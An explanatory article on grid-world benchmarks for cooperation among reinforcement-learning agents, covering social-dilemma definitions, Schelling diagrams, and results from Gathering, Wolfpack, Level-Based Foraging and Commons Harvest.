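# Grid-world benchmarks for cooperation among learning agents: sharing resources, defending against predators and dividing work

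## Background: grid worlds, learning agents and social dilemmas

A grid world is a simulated world divided into cells like a chessboard, where some cells hold walls, apples or stretches of river. Each agent is a program that controls one figure, which moves from cell to cell, sees a limited area around itself and acts one step at a time. Artificial intelligence researchers use grid worlds to study cooperation partly because a computer can run them millions of times, and partly because the designer decides exactly which actions benefit which agents. In these environments, each agent typically earns its own reward, and the behaviour that earns one agent the most can leave the group worse off. An environment becomes a benchmark when researchers fix its rules and scoring so that they can compare agents on it.

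### Learning by trial and error

At every step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The two-player worlds in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) are typical. The observation is a small colour image covering 15 cells ahead of the agent and 10 to either side. There are eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, fire a beam, and stand still. The world resets after 1,000 steps. Each run from start to reset is an episode, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode.

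The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action is its policy. Nobody writes the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent begins with random actions, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Leibo and colleagues used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the reward still to come if the agent sees o, does a, and then acts as well as it can. Learning consists of many small corrections to that estimate:

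Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

In this update, r is the reward the agent has just received, o′ is what it sees next, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to it there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the step turned out better than the estimate, the bracket is positive and the estimate rises. A neural network represents the estimates because there are too many possible images to list. The agent acts at random on every step at the start of training and on one step in ten by the end, so that it keeps trying different actions. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Many later studies adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q, but the cycle of observation, action and reward stays the same.

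The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. It matters a good deal for cooperation. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 by default. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. An agent that strips an orchard early in an episode loses hundreds of steps of future apples, but discounting gives most of that loss little weight. Some apparently selfish behaviour in these worlds may therefore come from short-sightedness.

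### Several learners in one world

A second learner makes the problem harder because each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behavior changes as they learn. An action that earned a high reward early in training may therefore stop doing so later.

Multi-agent grid worlds are usually described formally as partially observable Markov games. In state s, each of the N players sees part of the world, oᵢ = O(s, i), and draws an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). All players act at once. The transition function T(s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probabilities of the next state, and player i receives its own reward, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and actions, not on earlier history. Training aims to raise the expected sum of rᵢ over time, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. Because rᵢ and T depend on every player's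 actions, player i's reward depends on policies it does not control.

The designer also chooses which reward the agents learn from. Under individual reward, each agent trains on what it earns itself. Under common reward, all agents train on the group's total, which removes any conflict of interest between them but creates a credit-assignment problem. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, explain that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, the agents cannot tell from the shared reward which of them produced it. This can leave some agents idle while the rest do the work. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found that partly shared reward worked better than either individual or common reward in Clean Up, a game about a polluted river.

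### Fear, greed and the conditions for a dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which all do better if all cooperate, yet an individual can gain, or avoid a loss, by not cooperating. With two players and two choices, four payoffs describe the whole game. Leibo and colleagues give these standard examples, where each number is what one player receives:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
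|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

Greed means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (4 versus 3 in Chicken). Fear means that joint defection gives a higher payoff than being the only one to cooperate (1 versus 0 in the Stag Hunt). Both terms describe payoffs and don't imply that the agents feel emotions.

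Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players. Take a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperating and the other defecting. Let Rc(l) be the average return of a cooperator when l of its N − 1 co-players cooperate, and Rd(l) the average return of a defector in the same company. The game, together with those two sets of policies, is a sequential social dilemma if:

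1. Rc(N − 1) > Rd(0): universal cooperation pays each player more than universal defection.
2. Rc(N − 1) > Rc(0): universal cooperation pays more than cooperating alone among defectors.
3. Rd(l) > Rc(l) when l is small (fear), or when l is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues instead define l as the number of cooperators in the whole group, including the cooperator whose return is in question, so their Rc(0) is the return of a cooperator in a group with no cooperators. This slip can mislead. For example, suppose a contribution lowers the contributor's return by 1 and gives every player 2, including the contributor. Contributing then always raises a player's own return, so there is no dilemma. But within any group, non-contributors still end up 1 ahead of contributors, so the third condition, read literally, indicates both fear and greed. Counting only co-players avoids this, and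 Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) do so in *OpenSocialJax* when they plot their own results.

### A worked example and its Schelling diagram

Five players each decide whether to pay 4. Each payment gives 2 to every player, including the payer. If l others pay, a player nets 2(l + 1) − 4 by paying and 2l by keeping its money.

| Co-players who pay (l) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
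| Rc(l), for a player who pays | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rd(l), for a player who does not | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If everyone pays, each player gets 6, and if nobody pays, each gets 0. A player who pays alone loses 2. These payoffs meet the first two conditions. They also meet the fear and greed conditions, because a player who keeps the money ends up with 2 more than one who pays, whatever the others do.

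A Schelling diagram is a graph of these two rows. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced it in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) for choices between two options in which a person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. His opening example is hockey players who would all accept compulsory helmets but will not wear one alone. For the five players, the horizontal axis shows the number of cooperating co-players, from 0 to 4, and the vertical axis shows the return. The cooperator's line rises from −2 to 6, and the defector's line is always 2 higher, rising from 0 to 8.

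At each point on the diagram's horizontal axis, the higher line shows the better choice for one player, given what the others do, and here that choice is always to defect. But if every player defects, each gets 0 (the left end of the higher line), whereas each would get 6 if all cooperated (the right end of the lower line). Each payment leaves the payer with a net loss of 2 and gives the other four players 8 between them, so the group gains 6.

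The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate for them to do better than under universal defection, where everyone gets 0. Two cooperators only break even, but three get 2 each, even though the two defectors get 6. Du and colleagues call this number, here 3, the minimum viable coalition size, and note that a dilemma with a larger one generally takes more coordination to resolve.

Small changes to the rules can remove either fear or greed and leave the other. If the first payment gives everyone 5 and each later one gives everyone 2, a lone payer earns 1 instead of losing 2, so fear disappears. Greed remains, because once somebody else has paid, a player still does better by 2 by holding back. This is a five-player version of Chicken. If instead the payments produce nothing unless all five players pay, in which case everyone gets 10, greed disappears, because holding back when the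 other four have paid forfeits a profit of 6. Fear remains, because anyone who pays loses 4 if someone else doesn't. This is a Stag Hunt, and its two lines cross.

### From a button to a policy

Most older research on cooperation used games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a grid world, cooperating takes a sequence of actions that an agent has to learn by trial and error. To help keep a river clean, for example, an agent has to leave the apples, find the river, face the waste, fire a cleaning beam at it and walk back, and it earns nothing for most of that time. Until it has learned this sequence, it cannot choose to cooperate. A group of agents may therefore fail to cooperate because defection paid better or because the agents never learned how to do anything else.

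Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperation is a property of policies, not of single actions. It also comes in degrees, and an agent can see what another has begun to do and respond before it finishes. To decide which policies count as cooperative, they measured some behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam at the other, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. These details matter because agents behaved differently in the team's first two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, even though both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma on paper. Larger neural networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*).

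Researchers therefore have to estimate Rc and Rd by experiment, because they cannot work them out from the rules of a grid world alone. They mix cooperating and defecting agents in different proportions and average what the agents earn. They have obtained these agents in different ways. Hughes and colleagues altered the world, for instance by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. For the SocialJax environments, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from agents trained on common reward and defectors from agents trained on individual reward. For OpenSocialJax, whose agents are language models, Guo and colleagues wrote in each agent's instructions that it cared about the whole group or only about its own score.

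The results do not always agree. In the SocialJax orchards, an agent did better by cooperating when all its co-players cooperated, which indicates fear without greed. In the OpenSocialJax orchard, an agent earned more by defecting whatever the others did, which indicates both fear and greed. The two orchards also have different rules, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the definition of a social dilemma applies to an environment together with two sets of policies, so the statement "this environment is a Prisoner's Dilemma" is incomplete unless it specifies whose policies were used to draw the diagram.

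### Coordination problems, shared resources and public goods

Some failures to work together are pure coordination problems rather than dilemmas, and agents can solve them by finding a matching set of actions. Schelling mentions two people who meet on a path and must each pass on the left or the right. Neither cares which side, as long as the choices match, and once both keep right nobody gains by switching. Level-Based Foraging, in which agents may have to stand beside an item together to collect it, is largely a test of this kind of coordination. In a dilemma with greed, agents that have found matching actions can still abandon them, because each earns more by doing so.

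Social dilemmas differ in what cooperation requires. A common-pool resource, such as a pasture or an orchard, is open to everyone and can be destroyed by overuse, so people cooperate by limiting how much they take. A public good, such as a clean river, benefits everyone once somebody has provided it, including those who didn't help. Cooperating then means doing some of the work, and the temptation is to free ride, which is to enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others. Hughes and colleagues built one game of each type and point out that in both, defecting brings an immediate gain while the harm to the group builds up slowly.

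The distinction affects how to interpret a score. An agent that has learned nothing and wanders about does no damage to an orchard, so a count of the apples left on the trees can make it look restrained. Beside a dirty river, the same agent is a free rider because it does not help with the cleaning. An assessment of behaviour around a common-pool resource should therefore also check that the agents harvested well.

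### Assigned and learned roles

In many environments agents do different jobs, and these roles can be assigned or learned. The designer assigns a role by giving an agent its own abilities, rewards or written instructions, for example by creating a guard that can only guard. Agents learn a role when they specialise through training or experience, as when two of five identical agents end up cleaning and the other three pick apples. Only learned roles are evidence that agents can divide work among themselves, because assigned roles are the designer's choice.

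The words "cooperator" and "defector" also fit learned roles imperfectly. The two-player definition that Leibo and colleagues used also requires mutual cooperation to yield a higher reward than taking turns exploiting each other. The many-player version drops this condition, so universal cooperation may not be the best outcome for the group. Schelling had already graphed cases in which the collective total is highest when some people defect. If two agents can keep a river clean, a third cleaner wastes its time, and an agent that never cleans could be free riding or sensibly specializing in other work.

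When cleaning in OpenSocialJax became concentrated in fewer agents, Guo and colleagues used the team's total cleaning and returns to distinguish specialisation from free riding. They read the change as consistent with specialisation where both totals held up, and with free riding where both fell. This is a reasonable test of whether the work gets done, but it does not show whether the agents doing the work are worse off than the rest, which can happen even in an efficient team.

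Roles complicate the formal conditions too, since Rc and Rd assume that the players are interchangeable. A planter and a guard may earn quite different amounts from the same arrangement. For two players, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the inequalities to hold for each agent separately, so both must earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Du and colleagues add that differences in ability and taste can also make cooperation more valuable, because they allow agents to gain by trading.

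## Gathering, Wolfpack and Level-Based Foraging: competing for food and catching it together

Researchers trained several agents in a shared grid world long before deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put hunters and randomly moving prey in a small grid and asked whether hunters that share information do better than hunters that learn alone. A hunter could move up, down, left or right, saw only the cells around it, and knew the location of only the closest prey. Hunters received a reward for each capture and a small penalty for each move without one. They used Q-learning, storing their estimates in a table instead of using a neural network.

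In most of the tasks, one hunter could catch prey alone, and hunters that exchanged policies or successful episodes learned faster but ended up no better than the others. In the joint task, two hunters had to be in the prey's cell or next to it, and both received the reward. Independent hunters did badly at this task even though their interests coincided completely. With two prey in the grid, each hunter learned to head straight for one of them, and both hunters were penalized when they chased different prey. A hunter could not tell whether its partner was beside it or far away, so it could not learn to join its partner's chase.

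Tan then let each hunter see where its partner was. This greatly enlarged the table, so learning started slowly, but these hunters soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also told each other what they saw started even more slowly but ended up best. Both kinds kept their advantage even when there was only one prey, which Tan attributed to better ways of closing in on it. But when one hunter was enough for a capture, hunters that could see only a very short distance did worse in training if they shared what they saw.

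These hunters never had a reason not to cooperate. The two games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017 supplied one.

### The rules of Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed number of steps after a player picks it. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits "tag" the other player, who then leaves the game for a set time. Tagging earns no reward, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself for a while. Collecting peacefully counts as cooperating, and frequent attempts to tag count as defecting.

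In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets a lone reward, but if both wolves are in range, each gets a larger team reward. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it. Hunting together counts as cooperating and hunting alone as defecting.

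Each player learned only from its own rewards and had its own network, by default with two hidden layers of 32 units. Players treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. Leibo and colleagues varied the games and the learners. They measured aggression in Gathering by how often players fired the beam while both were in the game, and cooperation in Wolfpack by the average number of wolves per capture.

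| Change | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer apples | more beam use | – |
| Longer removal after tagging | more beam use | – |
| Larger team reward | – | more joint captures |
| Larger capture radius | – | more joint captures |
| Less discounting of later rewards | more beam use | more lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience | less beam use | fewer lone captures |
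| Larger network | more beam use | fewer lone captures |

Removing a rival can double a player's share when apples are scarce, but gains nothing when they return faster than one player can pick them. Differences in beam use appeared early in the 40 million steps of training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the cost of conflict, but a longer removal also makes a successful tag more valuable to the player who fires.

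The wolves learned two ways to hunt together. They either met first and then chased the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. The result for the capture radius is weaker evidence of cooperation than the result for the team reward, because more distant wolves count as present when the radius is wider. The number of wolves per capture can therefore rise without any change in behaviour.

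In Gathering, more patient agents, which discounted future rewards less, fought more. This was unexpected because short-sightedness can make agents strip an orchard. Leibo and colleagues explain that firing the beam takes time away from picking apples and brings a benefit only later, once the rival is gone. Patient wolves also hunted alone more often, but the researchers don't explain that result. Storing the last million steps of experience instead of the last 100,000 reduced defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra practice with the other player's behaviour helped players dodge the beam and helped wolves coordinate.

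### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

To estimate payoffs, Leibo and colleagues classified policies by their training conditions rather than by thresholds on behaviour. In Gathering, cooperators were trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, cooperators were trained with a large team reward and capture radius, and defectors with small ones. For each setting of a game, the researchers drew policies from both groups, matched them for an episode, and repeated this until the average returns settled.

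This gives four averages, one for each pairing a player can be in. Suppose that for some setting of Gathering they came out as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma (the numbers are illustrative):

| First player's return | Other player is peaceful | Other player tags |
|---|---|---|
| First player is peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| First player tags | 4 | 1 |

Greed here is 1, the gain from driving off a peaceful rival. Fear is also 1, the gain from tagging back instead of staying peaceful when the rival tags. Tagging back helps because two taggers tend to knock each other out alternately, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful victim never gets. Taking turns at being the victim would be worse than both staying peaceful, since a tagger and its victim together earn only 4, while two peaceful players earn 6.

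Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the setting.

A weakness of the method is that it tests policies in conditions they were not trained in. A player trained where apples were plentiful may have had little practice at dodging a beam, so its poor return against a tagger could reflect inexperience as well as the disadvantage of being peaceful. A peaceful player trained against taggers might lose less, which would reduce the fear measured in the matrix.

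### Why larger networks fought more and hunted together more

The study's best-known result is that larger networks produced more defection in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found this effect across the levels of scarcity they tried. They attribute the opposite effects to defection being the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering and cooperation the harder one in Wolfpack. To tag a rival in Gathering, a player has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice, whereas picking apples hardly depends on where the rival is. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, but a wolf that hunts jointly has to take the partner's position into account before it touches the prey. A payoff matrix does not represent how much coordination with the other player's movements each behaviour requires.

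This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate it. A further test could, for instance, widen the beam and check whether small networks then fight as much as large ones. The comparison also covered only two network sizes, and it does not show that more capable agents are generally more aggressive or more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues limit their model to the part of cooperation that arises from habit rather than deliberation. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, a later study of simulated predators, suggests that joint hunting needs rather little capacity, since apparently elaborate coordination came from a fairly simple mapping from situations to actions.

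### Level-Based Foraging and its reward rules

In Level-Based Foraging, agents can compete for some of the food but have to collect the rest together. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes the original rules. Every agent and food item has a whole-number level. Agents move through the grid and can try to load food in a neighbouring cell. Up to four agents can load an item together, and they succeed if their levels add up to at least the food's level. Each of them then earns a reward equal to the food's full level. On any step without such a reward, an agent loses 0.01.

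Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested an agent that had to work with partners it did not know. The agent made several guesses about how each partner behaves, such as "always goes to the closest food", and revised them as it watched. On a 10 × 10 grid with three players and eight foods, it completed 83 per cent of games within 1,000 steps, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for three other learning methods. Six people who played the same games completed all of them.

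Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward so that agents divide the value of a food item in proportion to their levels:

rᵢ = (food level × level of agent i) ÷ (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels)

If the agents collect everything, their returns add up to 1. This change can turn a coordination problem into a conflict of interest. For example, suppose two agents of level 2 have time to reach only one of two distant foods, one of level 3 and one of level 2. Either agent can load the level-2 food alone, but the level-3 food needs both. The table shows what an agent earns under each rule, ignoring the 0.01 penalty.

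| Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Value divided (2020) | Full level to each (original) | Group total to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large food | Large food | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Large food | Small food | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Small food | Large food | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Small food | Small food | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

When the agents divide the value, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent does better at the small food whatever its partner does (0.4 instead of 0.3 if the partner goes to the large food, 0.2 instead of 0 if it doesn't), but both get more if they both go to the large food than if they both go to the small one. Under the original rule, it is a Stag Hunt. Going to the large food is best if the partner goes too, and the only reason to stay away is fear that the partner won't come. If each agent receives the group's total, an agent never does worse by going to the large food, so neither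 greed nor fear is a reason to stay away.

The levels of the food matter as much. Suppose both items have level 4, so neither agent can load anything alone. Under the 2020 rule, each agent then earns 0.25 if they choose the same item and nothing if they choose different ones. This is a pure coordination problem, like Tan's problem of the two prey.

If the agents in the first example have time to reach both foods, they can collect everything and share a total of 1. Each gets 0.5 if they load both items together. If one agent first takes the small food alone and then helps with the large one, it gets 0.7 and its partner gets 0.3. Their interests still conflict over how to divide the total, but the group loses only time.

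Christianos and colleagues reported the fraction of food collected, which does not show which agents got it. They compared agents that learn only from their own experience with agents that also learn from one another's. Sharing experience made no significant difference on the easiest task. On the largest grid, which had 15 × 15 cells, three agents and four foods, agents that shared experience learned to collect some of the food, while the others showed no sign of learning. Agents seldom came across a reward by chance on this grid, so a low score there is poor evidence of selfishness.

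Researchers still use Level-Based Foraging, but in versions that test different things. Its code, *lb-foraging*, includes one option that forces agents to cooperate on every item and another that gives all agents the same reward. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) treats the game as having a shared objective. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every item requires joint effort, and each agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two players compete for five items on a 9 × 9 grid and splits the value of jointly collected food according to level. A score in Level-Based Foraging is weak evidence about cooperation under conflicting interests unless the paper also reports the reward rule, the food levels and the time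 limit.

### What later benchmarks changed

Gathering and Wolfpack are now mainly of historical interest as tests. They have only two learning players, so they can't be used to study free riding in larger groups, where one defector may go unnoticed. Hughes and colleagues studied larger groups in 2018. The prey in Tan's grid and Wolfpack cannot strike back, whereas prey in some later environments defend themselves together. The idea of a sequential social dilemma has lasted better than the two games, and Guo and colleagues built SocialJax around it in 2025.

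Commons Harvest also changes how apples regrow. In Gathering, an apple returns after the same delay however many the players have picked, so they can fight over apples but cannot exhaust the supply. In Commons Harvest, regrowth depends on how many apples are left nearby. This creates the kind of dilemma Leibo and colleagues had already suggested, in which agents must learn to harvest a renewable resource sustainably.

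## Commons Harvest: sharing an orchard that can be destroyed

In Commons Harvest, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. At every later step, an apple may grow back in the empty cell, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it. If none remain, the probability is zero, so agents that strip an isolated patch lose it for the rest of the episode. This regrowth rule comes from laboratory experiments with people that Marco Janssen and colleagues published in 2010.

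*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adapted the rule for learning agents. Hughes and colleagues changed the probabilities in 2018. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games, has a third set of probabilities, which SocialJax also uses.

| Apples within two cells | 2017 version | 2018 version | Melting Pot and SocialJax |
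|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

### How fast a patch recovers

In a plus-shaped patch of five cells, far from any other apples, each cell lies within two cells of the other four, so the number of apples on the patch determines the chance of regrowth for every empty cell. The table uses the Melting Pot probabilities. Its second row assumes that agents pick each new apple as soon as it appears.

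| Apples left on the patch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apples per 1,000 steps | 0 | 4 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| Average steps until the patch is full again | never | 380 | 130 | 60 | 40 |

An apple taken from a full patch grows back after 40 steps on average. A patch with only one apple left takes about 380 steps to recover, and 250 of those pass before the second apple appears. The best steady harvest leaves three apples in the patch and yields 50 apples per 1,000 steps. Leaving four halves that yield, and leaving only two cuts it to 15.

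Under the 2017 probabilities, the same patch recovers from one apple in about 90 steps, and under the 2018 ones in about 100. The Melting Pot orchard recovers much more slowly, so a policy that is sustainable in one version may destroy the orchard in another. The documentation of a later reimplementation, also called *Commons Harvest*, lists a probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.001 for a single neighbouring apple on one of its three maps, which shortens the recovery to about 230 steps.

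### Why agents take the last apple

Agapiou and colleagues point out that a lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. When other agents are present, each has a reason to take it before another agent does.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, leaving three apples on the plus-shaped patch and picking the regrowth is worth about 5 apples now to an agent that has the patch to itself. Eating all three is worth only 3, so the agent should leave them. If only one apple is left, waiting for the patch to recover is worth about 0.8, slightly less than eating it, though a more patient agent would still wait. Discounting alone can therefore explain why an agent finishes off a nearly bare patch, but not why it strips a healthy one.

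Sharing does explain that, because an agent that expects only a twelfth of the patch's later apples values them at about 0.4 and does far better by eating the three right away. It also can't save the patch by holding back alone, because the other eleven agents can eat what it leaves.

### Four measures of how a group is doing

Perolat and colleagues trained up to 12 agents together in one orchard. Each agent had its own neural network and its own reward. The agents learned by the same method as in Gathering and could again tag each other with a beam. One hit removed the target for 25 steps but gave neither agent a reward or penalty.

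An individual agent's return indicates little about the state of such a group, so the researchers defined four measures, each averaged over episodes. Here Rᵢ is agent i's return, N is the number of agents and T is the length of the episode.

- Efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) ÷ T, the number of apples the group picks per step.
- Equality: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) ÷ (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).
- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) ÷ N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i picks its apples.
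- Peace: P = (NT − steps that agents spend removed from the game) ÷ T, the average number of agents in play.

The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suppose four agents pick 70, 10, 10 and 10 apples. Three pairs of agents differ by 60 apples and the other pairs do not differ. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 360. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 100 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45 and an equality of 0.55. If each agent picks 25 apples, equality is 1. If one agent picks all 100, equality is 0.25, the lowest value possible with four agents.

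Neither equality nor sustainability measures the size of the harvest. Four agents that ruin the orchard after picking 5 apples each still score 1 for equality. For sustainability, a group that picks at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that takes everything in the first 200 steps scores about 100, but a group that picks a single apple at step 900 scores higher than either. Peace (P) is easiest to read as the average number of agents in play. If 12 agents suffer 120 hits in 1,000 steps, they lose 3,000 agent-steps between them and P is 9, the same as if three agents had been absent for the whole episode.

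### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

An agent trained alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal harvesting policy. The learning method could therefore discover sustainable harvesting when no other agents were taking apples.

Groups went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, agents wandered and ate the apples they came across. They found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose. The orchard stayed healthy for the whole episode, and efficiency was close to its peak.

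After about 900 episodes, the agents had all become good at finding and picking apples in dense patches, which led to a tragedy of the commons. By the middle of an episode they had eaten every apple, so nothing could grow back. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

The recovery phase, called maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. As in Gathering, agents learned to tag one another when apples were scarce, and gradually began to do so when they were plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose until both slightly exceeded their original levels. Tagging kept some agents out of the orchard at any given time, and the rest took apples slowly enough for the trees to recover, although the agents had not learned to hold back for one another's sake.

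A control experiment supports this explanation. Disabling the beam considerably lowered final sustainability, and agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. The effect should also depend on how long a hit keeps an agent away. In the reimplementation that *Commons Harvest* documents, a tagged agent waits only 4 steps, so the same number of hits would reduce harvesting far less than in the 2017 game.

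Hughes and colleagues tried fines instead of removals. In their five-agent orchard, an agent that hit another lost 1 unit of reward, and its target lost 50. They gave some agents an extra penalty for earning less than others, and one such agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined those that took too much. The orchard survived, but the fines used up a huge part of the group's reward, so the agents gained much less than the apple count suggests.

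### Guarding a territory

Tagging can also conserve apples by keeping others out of one place. To see whether an agent would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove others away and harvested sustainably there. It earned more than the other eleven, which roamed the rest of the map and generally stripped it.

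This is because, as in the calculation above, an agent that can keep others away receives all of the later harvest, so it benefits from leaving apples to regrow. Economists make the same argument for private ownership of a resource, and lobster fishers in some places have divided their grounds into territories. But only this agent had a weapon, so the experiment does not show what happens when all agents are equally armed.

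The researchers gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls. Three maps had identical apples in four regions. On one, each region had a single entrance; on another, each had two more; and the last had no interior walls. Among these, inequality was greatest on the single-entrance map, where agents could most easily keep others out. The first agent to learn to do so took most of the apples for a long time, though the others eventually caught up. Early learners had no such advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no interior walls. On a fourth map, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples, the other agents never caught up. Because the first three maps differed only in their walls, their results are good evidence that ease of exclusion caused the inequality.

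Perolat and colleagues also used Schelling diagrams to compare agents that tag with agents that do not. After 500 episodes, replacing any tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by tagging than by not tagging, however many others tagged, so self-interest leads all of them to tag. The group's return, however, was highest when seven agents did not tag, because taggers protect the apples but waste time fighting when there are too many of them.

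### The Open, Closed and Partnership maps

Melting Pot and SocialJax implement these ideas in three maps, which normally hold seven agents. Harvest: Open has no internal walls, so any agent can reach any patch. The orchard survives only if all the agents leave enough apples or if some of them drive away those that take too many.

In Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms with one entrance each. An agent inside can watch the entrance and tag whoever approaches. Agapiou and colleagues say this turns a hard multi-agent problem into several much easier single-agent problems. The agents left outside get few apples. If agents took turns in the rooms, they could in principle harvest as many apples and share them more fairly, but the researchers had never seen agents learn to do this. Their scoring would not reward turn-taking either, because it uses the average return of the agents under test,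 which is the same however they divide the apples.

Each room in Harvest: Partnership has two entrances, and an outside harvester that gets in through either one can strip the whole room of apples. Guarding the room therefore takes two agents, each relying on the other to hold one entrance. In the Melting Pot version, two agents start inside, and an agent that leaves the game after a hit reappears outside.

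Each guard also relies on its partner not to overharvest. On the plus-shaped patch, at a discount factor of 0.99, a guard's half of the later harvest is worth about 2.5 apples now, while eating the three remaining apples at once is worth 3. So unlike a lone guard in Closed, two guards who keep everybody else out may still face a small dilemma between themselves.

Walls make exclusion possible but do not ensure that agents learn it. Guo and colleagues trained agents on all three SocialJax maps and obtained these mean returns:

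| Map | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 |

Under individual reward, the rooms hardly helped. Agents left fewer than two apples on the map, compared with about 18 to 24 under common reward. Territories did form in the 2017 study, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In the main SocialJax runs, one network controlled all the agents, which might have made it harder for one of them to become a guard, but separate networks gave essentially the same results. Another possible cause is the harsher regrowth rule. If a nearly stripped patch takes 380 steps to recover instead of 90, agents that are still learning will seldom see one recover, so they have little chance to discover that guarding a patch increases their reward.

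With common reward, Open was the most productive of the three maps, and no agent there has to spend time at a door or walk around walls. It was also the only map that needed fully common reward to come near its best return.

### What one defector does to each map

Hughes and colleagues measured a Schelling diagram for their five-agent orchard and confirmed that it was a social dilemma. Guo and colleagues averaged the returns of common-reward cooperators and individual-reward defectors over 30 episodes, and their diagrams also show how the layout changes the damage a defector can do.

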